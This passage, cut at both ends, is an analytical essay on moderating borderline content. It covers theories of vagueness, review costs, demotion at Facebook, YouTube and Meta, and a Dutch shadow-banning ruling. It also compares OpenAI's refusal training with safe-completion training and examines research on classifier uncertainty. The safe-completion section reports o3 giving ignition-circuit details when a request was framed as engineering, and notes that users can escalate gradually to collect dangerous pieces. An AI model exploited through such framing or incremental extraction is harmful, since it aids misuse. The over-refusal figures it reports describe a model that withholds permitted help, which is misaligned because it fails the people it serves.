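So the usual review band may contain borderline cases, but it isn't a collection of them. A platform that wanted a band with all four marks would have to build it differently, for instance by judging each post under several reasonable readings of the rule and sending it to review when those readings conflict. The platform would then pay for some reviews that the cost calculation doesn't justify and skip others that would save money.

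### What a reviewer does with a borderline case

Suppose the comment "bot" reaches a reviewer who has read the whole thread and knows the rule well. What the reviewer adds depends on what a borderline case is.

According to Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, summarizes the view as saying that there is no real indeterminacy between red and not red, only ignorance. Alxatib and Pelletier explain why the ignorance would be permanent. If a heap needs some exact minimum number of grains, a pile with one grain fewer looks the same, so nobody could tell by looking at either pile which side of the line it was on.

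On the epistemicist account, the reviewer guesses at a hidden fact, and a more senior reviewer has no better evidence. Guessing can cost more than blocking the comment automatically. At the earlier prices, automatically blocking a comment with a 50% chance of being a violation has an expected cost of $1. If the reviewer does no better than chance, one comment in four is a violation left up and one in four is a harmless comment taken down. The expected cost of a review is then $6, made up of $5 for violations left up, $0.50 for harmless comments taken down and the $0.50 fee. An epistemicist could still recommend escalation when the first reviewer has missed an ordinary fact, such as who the target was, but not to resolve the vagueness itself.

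Other philosophers think the reviewer makes a decision that the rule leaves open. In Soames's *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, a word such as "blue" gets its meaning through a process that leaves it only partially defined. Stewart Shapiro holds that competent speakers may judge a borderline case either way, and Diana Raffman holds that a vague word can be applied in several equally permissible ways. Raffman's evidence includes an experiment in which people's judgments of colours depended on the colours they had just seen. A reviewer's decision about whether "bot" applies might similarly depend on the previous comment in the queue, and on Raffman's account that decision needn't be a mistake.

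The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example of a rule with a vague boundary. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates. A judge who has to rule on roller skates must therefore use discretion, taking into account what the ban is for.

Rayo's *Vague Representation* (2008) extends the idea to language in general, arguing that mastering a language involves a kind of decision-making and not just following rules. Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* gives a simple model of such a decision. A creature that finds a fruit tree can tell its companion only by hooting or yelping. For some trees, both calls carry a substantial and nearly equal risk of misleading the companion. The choice is then hard even though the creature can see the tree perfectly well. It would be easier if the creature knew how its companion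 would interpret each call.

If this is what reviewers do, their work on borderline cases should be judged by consistency rather than accuracy, because neither answer is an error. Two users who call someone a "bot" in similar circumstances can fairly complain if only one of them has the comment removed. A platform would have reason to give such cases to someone with the authority to set a precedent, and to record the ruling so that other reviewers follow it. A panel that voted on such a case would be making policy rather than finding out what the policy already was.

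On Stephen Schiffer's account, the reviewer reports a state of mind. In *The things we mean* (2003), he distinguishes ordinary partial belief, which should obey the laws of probability, from a "vagueness-related" kind that need not. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the difference with a line of soldiers, each shorter than the last. An onlooker becomes less confident that the men are tall, but doesn't think some further fact about their tallness is missing. It also sounds odd to say that each soldier is less likely to be tall than the one before, though it sounds natural to say that each is less likely to be over 5 feet 10 inches.

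When a borderline case leaves one reviewer torn, a second reviewer with the same information would probably be torn too. If the review form allows only "remove" and "keep", both have to give a firmer answer than they believe.

### Two doubts at once

Schiffer's distinction affects how partial beliefs combine, and a platform could calculate the difference. MacFarlane illustrates this with two coins in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*. If both coins are fair, the chance that coin A lands heads and coin B lands tails is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But if A is borderline shiny and B is borderline old, and someone half-believes each description, it seems reasonable for them to half-believe that A is shiny and B is old. The combined figure is then still about 0.5. Schiffer's rule for such cases takes the lower of the two figures instead of multiplying them.

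Facebook's rule on character claims protects private adults, so a violation needs both a character claim and a private target. A comment might call a blogger with a few thousand followers a "bot". If the blogger is a borderline private adult and "bot" is a borderline character claim, Schiffer's rule gives 0.5 for a violation. If the doubts instead come from independent gaps in the facts, and each condition has a probability of 0.5, multiplying gives 0.25. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, the comment goes to a reviewer at 0.5 and stays up automatically at 0.25. For a rule with five vague conditions, the results would be 0.5 and 0.03. Software that always multiplies will therefore clear many comments that are borderline in several ways.

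Wright sees this as a serious objection to epistemicism. If vagueness were ignorance of a sharp boundary, doubts about "fat" and "bald" should combine in the same way as doubts about a man's exact weight and number of hairs. They don't seem to, although the argument relies on what philosophers find reasonable.

But Schiffer's own rules have problems. MacFarlane adapts an example in which Tek is taller than Tim and both are borderline tall, so "Tek is tall" gets 0.5 and "Tim is tall" gets 0.4. "Tim and Tek are both tall" then gets 0.4. But "Tek is not tall" gets 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not" also gets 0.4, which is absurd because Tim is shorter. In moderation, this would mean taking seriously the possibility that a mild insult breaks the rule and a harsher one of the same kind doesn't.

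Cases that mix vagueness with missing facts are even harder. Schiffer requires the two kinds of belief in a statement, plus the two kinds of belief in its denial, to add up to 1. In MacFarlane's example of a man who may be bald and a woman who may be tall, Schiffer's rules give a total of 0.97. Schiffer then revised the rules, but MacFarlane's *Reply to Schiffer* gives a counterexample to the revised version, with a total of 0.95. Actual moderation cases are often mixed, so this theory doesn't yet give platforms a working formula.

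Wright notes that a neurological disorder might give someone the same kind of half-belief about whether it will snow tomorrow. If Schiffer answers that the belief must come from the person's understanding of the word, then the vagueness seems to lie in the word, and the belief is only its effect. A reviewer's hesitation is therefore some evidence that the rule is vague, but a tired or confused reviewer might feel much the same.

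### Whether people treat vagueness as ignorance

Epistemicists can reply that ordinary speakers do treat vague words as if they had hidden boundaries. *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (Bonini, Osherson and colleagues, 1999), which Williamson co-wrote, tested this on Italian students. In the main experiments, 320 students gave the smallest value at which a description such as "tall" becomes true, and 332 others gave the largest value at which it is false. Other questions included old people, long films and expensive cars.

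The two groups' answers left a gap. In one study, "tall" became true at about 180 cm on average but stopped being false at about 164 cm. "Old" became true at 77 and stopped being false at 62. A final study used quantities with a sharp but unfamiliar value, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians, and gaps appeared there too. Bonini and colleagues concluded that people represent a vague word as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know. They explained the gap by suggesting that people would rather withhold a word than misapply it, so both groups chose values some distance from where they thought the boundary might be.

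Alxatib and Pelletier draw a different conclusion from the main results. If "tall" is true only of men who are tall on every reasonable cut-off, and false only of men who are tall on none, we should expect a gap. Bonini and colleagues had objected that people aren't aware of sharp edges around such a gap. But people aren't aware of the epistemicist's hidden line either, so the objection counts equally against both theories.

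The gaps may also have come from the questionnaire. It asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall, but the answer line read "if his height is greater than or equal to ____". Someone who puts the minimum at 170 cm can truthfully write 180 there. For *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) gave Canadian students either the original questions in English or versions without this ambiguity.

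| Study | Description | Smallest height that fits | Largest height that does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonini and colleagues | "tall" | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm | Gap of 15.4 cm |
| Bonini and colleagues | average height | 171.5 cm | 150.5 cm | Gap of 21.0 cm |
| Serchuk and colleagues, original wording | "tall" | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm | Gap of 5.2 cm |
| Serchuk and colleagues, original wording | average height | 173.5 cm | 170.3 cm | Gap of 3.2 cm |
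| Serchuk and colleagues, clearer wording | "tall" | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm | Overlap of 6.7 cm |
| Serchuk and colleagues, clearer wording | average height | 164.9 cm | 167.7 cm | Overlap of 2.8 cm |

With clearer wording, the gap for "tall" became an overlap, and "old" and "long" showed no significant difference between the groups. The results for vague and sharp descriptions were still similar in some ways, but Serchuk and colleagues argue that this could equally mean that people treat "average height" as a vague phrase, as when they describe a friend as of average height.

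They also object that asking for "the smallest height" assumes one exists. Some of their participants left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. In their view, no experiment like this can reliably support any theory of vagueness. Even a clear result would be evidence only about how people think about vague words. For example, reviewers could all believe that "negative character claim" has a hidden boundary even if Facebook had never drawn one.

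## Graded responses in place of review: demotion and partial answers

If the word "bot" only half fits the phrase "negative character claim", both answers on a reviewer's form are too strong. On the fourth view of the middle category, the platform should give such a comment an intermediate response, such as demotion (showing it to fewer people without removing it). Supporters of this view think review bands exist mainly because moderation systems have so few responses to choose from.

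A graded response would also avoid a sudden jump at the threshold. With a removal threshold at 0.7, a comment that scores 0.69 keeps its whole audience and one that scores 0.71 loses all of it. If reach fell gradually as the score rose, the two comments would get almost the same treatment. Software can also demote a post immediately without review, so the number of reviewers doesn't limit how many posts it can handle.

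### Zuckerberg's two curves

Mark Zuckerberg made a different argument, about incentives, in a November 2018 note that Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. He wrote that, according to the company's research, people engage more with content on average as it gets close to the line between allowed and prohibited, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. For example, engagement was higher for revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and for offensive posts that fell outside Facebook's definition of hate speech.

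Two graphs illustrated the idea. One shows the "natural" pattern, in which engagement climbs as content approaches the line, rewarding people for posting the most provocative thing they can get away with. The other shows the adjusted pattern, in which Facebook's software detects content near the line and distributes it less, so the curve falls as content gets more sensational.

Facebook has to cut reach steeply to reverse the incentive. Suppose posts at the line attract three times as much engagement as mild ones, and reach is proportional to engagement. Halving their reach would still leave them with one and a half times the audience of a mild post. Facebook would have to cut their reach by more than two thirds to give them a smaller audience than mild posts.

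Zuckerberg published no data with the curves, and the note doesn't explain how Facebook measured engagement or closeness to the line, or how steep the rise was. Gillespie (2022), a Microsoft researcher, remarks in *Do Not Recommend?*, a study of demotion, that the two figures "look mathematical, but are not". Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) report in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, denied that extreme content gets more engagement, but they were sceptical of his denial.

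Zuckerberg argued that engagement peaks at the line wherever it is drawn, so a stricter rule would not solve the problem. But if people just prefer more sensational posts, a stricter rule would lower the peak by removing the most engaging ones. The peak would stay as high only if people are attracted to whatever is nearly forbidden. Facebook could have tested this by comparing engagement before and after it changed a rule, but the note reports no such comparison.

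### Nearly breaking a rule and probably breaking it

Zuckerberg used "borderline" for content that comes close to breaking the rules but doesn't. Moderation teams also use it for unreviewed content that may well break a rule. A sharp photo of someone in a swimsuit and a suggestive pose is borderline in the first sense, because it is provocative but clearly not nudity. A blurred photo that might show a naked person is borderline in the second. Moderators demote the swimsuit photo because of how provocative it is, and the blurred one because they could be wrong about whether it breaks the rules.

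Meta has demoted both "borderline" and "likely violating" content. Its product director Anna Stepanov announced a public list of demotion rules in September 2021, and an update that December revised the definitions of the two categories separately (Stepanov, 2021, *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*). Meta deleted the "borderline" guideline in October 2023 but kept the other, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that its systems predict are probably violations but that nobody has confirmed. If someone confirms the violation, Meta removes the post.

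According to Gillespie, Facebook seemed to use the same classifiers for removal and demotion, removing posts with high scores and demoting those with slightly lower scores. This treats the probability that a post breaks the rules as a measure of how close it comes to breaking them. A very good classifier would give the swimsuit photo a score near 0, so improving the classifier would make it catch fewer of the borderline posts Zuckerberg described. YouTube avoided this problem by training a separate classifier on people's judgments of which videos were borderline or harmful.

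### YouTube's experiment with recommendations

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content.

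By December, the company had made more than 30 changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compared four weeks in September and October with January. YouTube didn't identify the videos it had demoted, so outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement. Up to nine outside evaluators had rated each video used to train the classifier, and doctors had assessed some medical claims.

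Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid built a classifier for conspiracy videos and applied it to more than 8 million recommendations, collected over 15 months from about 1,000 news and information channels. At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations led to conspiracy videos. By early June 2019 the share had briefly fallen to 3%, which broadly supports YouTube's account. But when they gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos, they found that the improvement partly reversed after May, and that by early 2020 conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common than at the announcement. They counted recommendations to viewers who weren't logged in, while YouTube measured watch time, so the 40% and YouTube's 70% could both be right.

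They also found few recommendations for the three topics YouTube had named, but other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. YouTube may have worked hardest on the examples the public was watching.

Demoted videos can still spread through links on other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compared sharing on Twitter and Reddit before and after the announcement. Sharing of known conspiracy videos trended downwards on both, but sharing of videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories rose on Reddit. Viewers may have moved to these channels' less extreme videos, which the demotion missed, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

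### When a middle penalty pays

Suppose, as before, that a miss costs $20 and a false alarm costs $2, and that 100 posts each have a 50% chance of being harmful. Allowing them all would cost $1,000, and blocking them all would cost $100. If the platform instead halves their reach, and both kinds of cost are proportional to reach, the 50 harmful posts cost $500 and the 50 harmless ones cost $50. The total, $550, is exactly midway between the other two, so demotion is worse than blocking here. It is partly wrong for every post, including the 50 harmful ones that blocking would have handled correctly.

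If demotion reduces a post's harm and value by the same share, its expected loss is an average of the losses from allowing and blocking, so it can't do better than the better of the two at any probability. It can do better than both only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the value, which is plausible for some posts. A hoax may do most of its damage among strangers who are shown it as a recommendation, while a harmless post may matter most to the poster's own followers, who can still see it after demotion.

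Let *a* be the share of a harmful post's damage that remains after demotion, and *b* the loss from demoting a harmless post as a share of the loss from a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of harm, demotion has an expected loss of 20*ap* + 2*b*(1 − *p*). It beats both alternatives for some range of probabilities exactly when *a* + *b* is less than 1. In the proportional example, *a* and *b* were both 0.5, so their sum was 1 and demotion gained nothing.

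Suppose instead that demotion leaves 20% of the harm and imposes 25% of the cost of a false alarm.

| Chance of harm | Allow | Demote | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 | $0.54 | $1.98 | Allow |
| 9% | $1.80 | $0.82 | $1.82 | Demote |
| 20% | $4.00 | $1.20 | $1.60 | Demote |
| 50% | $10.00 | $2.25 | $1.00 | Block |

Demotion is the cheapest of the three between about 3% and 27%, though a perfect review at $0.50 would be better across that range. If a shortage of reviewers raises the price of a review to $1.20, as in the earlier queue, the platform should demote posts between 3% and 20%, review those between 20% and 40%, and block those above 40%. Demotion then frees reviewers for the posts where review saves the most.

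The same condition applies when the facts are clear and the only issue is how bad a post is. The swimsuit photo may do some harm and have some value, and reducing its reach helps only if the harm falls faster than the value. So a post that is only somewhat harmful doesn't automatically call for demotion. Zuckerberg's incentive argument could still justify demoting it, because demotion also affects what people choose to post next.

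### Meta's retreat from demotion

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would drop most of its demotions for suspected violations and require greater confidence for the rest. Joel Kaplan, a Meta executive, wrote that the company was demoting "too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards". The change would be reasonable if Meta had concluded that demotion hurts harmless posts more than it used to think, since a higher *b* raises the probability of violation at which demotion becomes worthwhile.

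Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that Meta had also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States. The company's own analyses had found that its classifiers could cut the reach of viral hoaxes by more than 90%. A spokesman wouldn't say which other demotions were ending.

In July 2025 Meta deleted fourteen of its demotion guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content, suspiciously viral posts and people who repeatedly broke its rules. It kept the guideline on likely violations, and a March 2026 version of that guideline listed nine areas, including hate speech, bullying, graphic violence and scams. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still listed misinformation in April 2025, which is consistent with a change that applied only to the United States.

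Meta now uses personalised ranking for content that comes close to breaking its rules. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* explains that the company makes sexually suggestive photos, profanity, gory images and borderline hate speech less visible to people who prefer not to see them. In 2018, Facebook instead planned to show less of this content by default, because people engage even with posts they dislike. If Meta infers preferences mainly from engagement, the people most drawn to provocative posts will keep seeing them.

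### Secret penalties and the duty to explain them

Demotion is harder for users to notice than removal, because the post stays where it was and its small audience could just mean that people weren't interested. Users who don't notice the penalty can't appeal it. Gillespie, who talked to at least a dozen employees of five platforms, heard that companies find demotion less politically risky than removal. It also lets them keep earning money from users who look for the content. In 2022 the companies left demotions out of their transparency reports.

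Even a willing company would struggle to report how much reach a post lost through demotion. A post has no normal reach to compare with, because its audience depends on who sees it early, what else is in the news and how the ranking software is set that day. But this difficulty is a weaker excuse for not telling users about the demotion at all.

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires that notice. It obliges platforms to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for restricting content, and it lists demotion among the restrictions. The duty applies when a platform acts because it considers the content illegal or incompatible with its terms, which covers demotion for a suspected violation. The platform could argue that it owes no explanation for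 demoting the swimsuit photo because its terms allow the content, though a court might treat the demotion guidelines as part of those terms.

Users have tested the law in court. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted a link on X to a news article that contained the term "child porn". The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X's automated detection flagged the post, and X then restricted the account without telling Mekić, a practice known as shadow banning. Other users said they could no longer find the account, according to Leiden University (2025). X at first sent only a general reply. In January 2024 it admitted wrongly linking the post to child sexual exploitation, according to a case summary by IRIS Merlin.

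Mekić sued without a lawyer under a small claims procedure, and the Court of Amsterdam (2024) issued its order that July. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the order as the first known ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act. Mekić had asked for $1.87, according to the case note *Shadowbanned on X*. In related proceedings over personal data, the court ordered X to disclose how it had processed Mekić's data or face a €4,000 penalty, but the two sides were back in court in March 2025.

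Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the duty forces platforms to explain themselves to trolls and practically outlaws restricting malicious users without their knowledge. This is a drawback, since secrecy can delay a spammer's move to a new account. But Mekić's post was about child abuse policy, and the explanation took about three months to arrive, although X maintained that it had notified Mekić several times. A prompt notice would have let Mekić point out the mistake at once.

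Users can also challenge shadow bans under data protection law. IRIS Merlin summarises a ruling that Meta had shadow banned a user in breach of good faith and of European rules on automated decisions, which include a right to human intervention. The court noted that Meta had restricted the user's personal accounts but not the paid advertising accounts, and it limited its judgment to that case.

### Partial answers from chatbots

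A chatbot can't show an answer to fewer people, but it can leave out the dangerous parts. In August 2025 OpenAI described training GPT-5 to do this with a method called safe-completion training. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to judge the user's request, then either answer in full or refuse.

The firework question shows the weakness of that approach. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 supplied all the requested technical details of an ignition circuit. It refused to give the same details when the request began by asking how to light the material from a distance.

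Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model trains on examples written with the safety policy in view and learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In the second, graders score the model's answers for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), each from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is *h* × *s*.

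Suppose full instructions are as helpful as possible but completely unsafe. Their reward, helpfulness times safety, is 1 × 0, or 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1, or 0.1, and a general explanation 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. Adding a few risky details could raise helpfulness to 0.8 but cut safety to 0.5, for a reward of 0.4. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without giving up much safety. Useful alternatives also count as help, so a refusal that offers them can score well.

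Like demotion, a partial answer works well when it keeps most of the value and removes most of the harm. An overview of how car thieves operate can help a car owner without teaching a thief much. The firework question suits a partial answer less well, because the student and the bomb-maker both need the numbers. GPT-5's published answer withheld all the numbers and offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit formula with the values left blank, so a student would still lack the answer to the exercise.

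OpenAI also changed its policy. The old one depended on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one depends on whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation" of harm. GPT-5 should still refuse even general information to someone who announces a plan to blow up a building. When the intent is unclear, the model no longer has to guess it, but it does have to judge whether an answer is detailed enough to be "meaningful" help, and that word has borderline cases just as "serious uplift" does. During training, a borderline answer can get a safety score between 0 and 1, but in OpenAI's tests the graders had to label it safe or unsafe.

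OpenAI compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with each method. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 requests, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched model | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
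| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence for the method and shows a large gain in helpfulness with little change in safety. A larger test, on about 9,000 requests graded by an AI model, gave similar results overall. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model's helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, because a bare refusal got the lowest mark by definition. The model was also slightly less safe than its matched counterpart on malicious requests about illicit activity, though OpenAI thought the additional failures were probably less serious.

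GPT-5's remaining failures were generally milder too. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the training reward scores one answer at a time, so a user who moves gradually from general to specific questions, a tactic OpenAI describes, might collect several acceptable answers that are dangerous together.

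Later research has continued to focus on the output, but some of it keeps the refusal boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes SafeSteer, which pushes a model towards safe content by adjusting its internal activity as it answers. *ALTSTEER*'s own method keeps the decision to refuse and adds explanations and constructive alternatives. Such a model is more useful to the people it refuses, but it still has to decide whether to refuse the person asking about fireworks.

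## Whether confidence scores can separate an unsure classifier from a vague policy

If a platform knew why its classifier was unsure, it could respond differently to each kind of doubt. It could collect training examples for the emoji insult, ask the firework user what the figure is for, and have its policy team rule on "bot". The cost and queue views don't depend on this information. But anyone who thinks the middle category is the boundary of a vague rule must be able to tell the vague cases from the rest.

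A single confidence score can't show whether the classifier is unsure or the policy is vague, so researchers have tried asking the model for its reason, looking at several scores at once, and handling each kind of doubt differently.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context or training would let a model do better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

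One way to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their scores. If every model gives an item 0.5, the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If half give it 0 and half give it 1, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty looks epistemic. In information theory, the total uncertainty (the entropy of the average score) equals the average uncertainty of the individual models plus a term for their disagreement. Both items have 1 bit of total uncertainty, which comes entirely from the individual models in the first case and entirely from their disagreement in the second.

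Researchers dispute whether disagreement between models is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case where only two possible models remain, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by the number of models remaining.

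The emoji insult is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about the firework question is aleatoric, or irreducible, if the system has only the sentence, but not if it can also use the earlier conversation. Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on the information available to the system.

"Bot" doesn't fit well into either the epistemic or the aleatoric category. The rule doesn't specify how to treat it, so more examples won't resolve the doubt, which means it isn't epistemic in the usual sense. The doubt also doesn't come from chance, and Facebook could remove it by rewriting the rule, unlike the uncertainty of a coin toss. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) counts ambiguous language as aleatoric because even a perfect model couldn't resolve it, but adds that the two categories alone are insufficient for language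 models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls them "too crude".

Comparing several models wouldn't help much with "bot" either, because the result would depend on how the platform had divided its training labels among them. If reviewers had split evenly and every model had been trained on all their labels, each model would return about 0.5, and the comment would look like the firework question. Models each trained on a different reviewer's labels would make it look like the emoji insult, with some returning 0.02 and others 0.98.

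A rule can be unclear because it is ambiguous or because it is vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that "harmful" is ambiguous because it could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. If a platform chooses "emotional harm", the rule is still vague because it doesn't specify how upset somebody has to be.

### Asking the model why it is unsure

Bachar and colleagues ask a language model whether an item falls under a policy, with separate answers for unclear evidence and an unclear policy. The model must reply with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for "inconclusive evidence" or 3 for "inconclusive definition". A video with an unclear frame should get a 2, and an edge case that the guidelines don't cover should get a 3. Because each answer is one digit, the researchers can easily read off the probability the model gave to each option.

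A second, much simpler model then estimates the chance that the first model's answer is correct. It uses three groups of signals:

- the probabilities of the possible answers, including the gap between the top two
- the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 100
- whether the model chose one of the "inconclusive" answers

The second model is a ridge regression, which adds up the signals with different weights and penalises large weights. If its estimate falls below a threshold, usually near 0.5, the item goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues would send items with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers, and use items with inconclusive definitions to update the policy or retrain the model. However, they tested only the choice between trusting an answer and escalating it, not whether sending cases to different places by cause improves anything.

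The researchers used two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each pairing of a text and a label counts as a separate item. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, about war and injury, drugs and alcohol, or content for children. The test sets contained about 900 text items and 300 videos. For each language model, the researchers fixed the number of wrong answers at 150 for text and 45 for video.

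On text, the second model beat simple confidence thresholds for all seven language models tested. With gpt-4o-mini, the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one rose from 84% to 93%, though with gpt-4o it barely changed. On video, this ranking improved for only three of nine models. It got slightly worse for five and fell from 75% to 68% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. All of these language models are well behind today's best.

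The researchers also removed one group of signals at a time. For most models, removing the answer probabilities raised costs more than removing any other group. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Removing the "inconclusive" answers had its clearest effect on two of the Gemini models.

This last result shows that an "inconclusive" answer helps predict errors, but not that the model had identified the right cause. The researchers removed both kinds of "inconclusive" answer together, so the result doesn't show whether separating them helps. The result may also have a simpler explanation. In the paper, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference label. If those labels are all yes or no, "inconclusive definition" always counts as an error, even when the rule leaves the case open. The second model could then predict these errors without any information about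 vagueness.

A better test would compare the model's stated cause with a judgment by people who know the policy. There is some reason to expect disappointing results. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), direct ratings by a language model failed to distinguish policies written to produce agreement from policies written to produce disagreement. The two sets were distinguished by DELTA, a measure of how far raters disagree when each policy is applied to particular cases.

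Bachar and colleagues also label missing evidence as aleatoric and policy gaps as epistemic, which is questionable. If a transcript would explain the unclear frame, the doubt is reducible, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition. A policy gap is reducible only in that somebody can fill it, and more data on the same rule won't do that. The labels matter because they suggest the wrong remedies. A senior reviewer who gets the same unclear frame needs the transcript more than experience, and retraining a model on "bot" would mainly teach it what reviewers tend to do.

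### A caught error counted twice

The largest saving in the paper is for gpt-4o-mini on text. Trusting every answer costs $127, and the new method appears to reduce that to $38. The formula for the total is:

cost = (error price × missed errors) + ((review price − error price) × caught errors) + (review price × correct answers sent to review)

The formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving the error out of the cost of missed errors and then by subtracting its price from the total. The subtraction would be right if the total were relative to trusting every answer, as the paper describes it. But missed errors should then add nothing, because trusting every answer would have missed them too.

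The paper doesn't state the cost of an error or a review in dollars, but its tables allow an estimate of both. If 150 errors cost $127, each costs about $0.85. A review costs about 0.64 times as much, or $0.54. The method sent 148 answers to review, and the formula gives a total near $38 only if about 100 of those answers were wrong and 50 other errors got through.

| Item | Paper's formula | Plain accounting |
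|---|---|---|
| 50 missed errors at $0.85 | $42.50 | $42.50 |
| 148 reviews at $0.54 | $79.92 | $79.92 |
| Credit for 100 caught errors | −$85.00 | None |
| Total | $37.42 | $122.42 |

The method therefore seems to save about $5, not the $89 the paper reports. The published accuracy scores imply slightly more caught errors, about 105, which would put the plain total between $118 and $127. Recalculated the same way, the reported fall from $42 to $22 for gpt-4o-mini on video becomes a rise to about $56.

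The small saving makes sense under Chow's rule. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worth its cost only when the answer has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, and about 68% of the escalated answers were wrong. If a review cost a fifth as much as an error, the total with the same 148 escalations would fall from $127 to about $68. The second model is still much better than the simple thresholds, which would cost more than $200 under plain accounting because they sent over 300 answers to review.

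Another table in the paper varies the price of a review, and its figures can't all come from the formula. With the threshold fixed, the cost under the formula can only rise steadily as reviews get more expensive, but the cost listed for gpt-4o-mini falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178.

### Doubt that belongs to the model

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

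Some of this came from the option letters rather than the content. The models chose between option A, to flag the item, and option B, to leave it alone. On a benchmark of moral and immoral actions, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral ones. When Hu swapped the letters, it missed 2%, but its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. A platform that used such a model could misread a preference for one letter as doubt about the rule.

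All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts a score to log-odds, divides by a number T and converts back. For Gemma-2-9B the best T was about 6.2. Dividing by 6.2 reduces the log-odds of a 0.99 score from 4.6 to 0.74, which converts back to a score of 0.68. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about a third to a sixth of its original size, depending on the model.

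Like most recalibration, this adds no information about any post and leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the thousand most doubtful items stay the same. But if the platform keeps its thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, the review band can grow enormously. With T at 6.2, it includes every item whose original score was between about 0.005 and 0.995.

A model's confidence ranking partly predicts which items it will get wrong. When Hu let each model decide only the half of the items it was most confident about, Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

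These results mainly cover clear cases. One of the benchmarks, ToxiGen, contains statements about social groups that people rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu treated 1 and 2 as harmless and 4 and 5 as harmful, and excluded everything rated 3. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the statements most likely to be borderline. That could be a large loss, since *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToxiGen's annotators agreed only moderately about harmfulness. The other six benchmarks also seem fairly clear, since two newer models that relabelled 150 of their items agreed almost perfectly with each other. *Safety-Flag* therefore provides good evidence that confidence can reveal an unsure classifier, but little evidence about vague policies.

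### Cases on which people disagree

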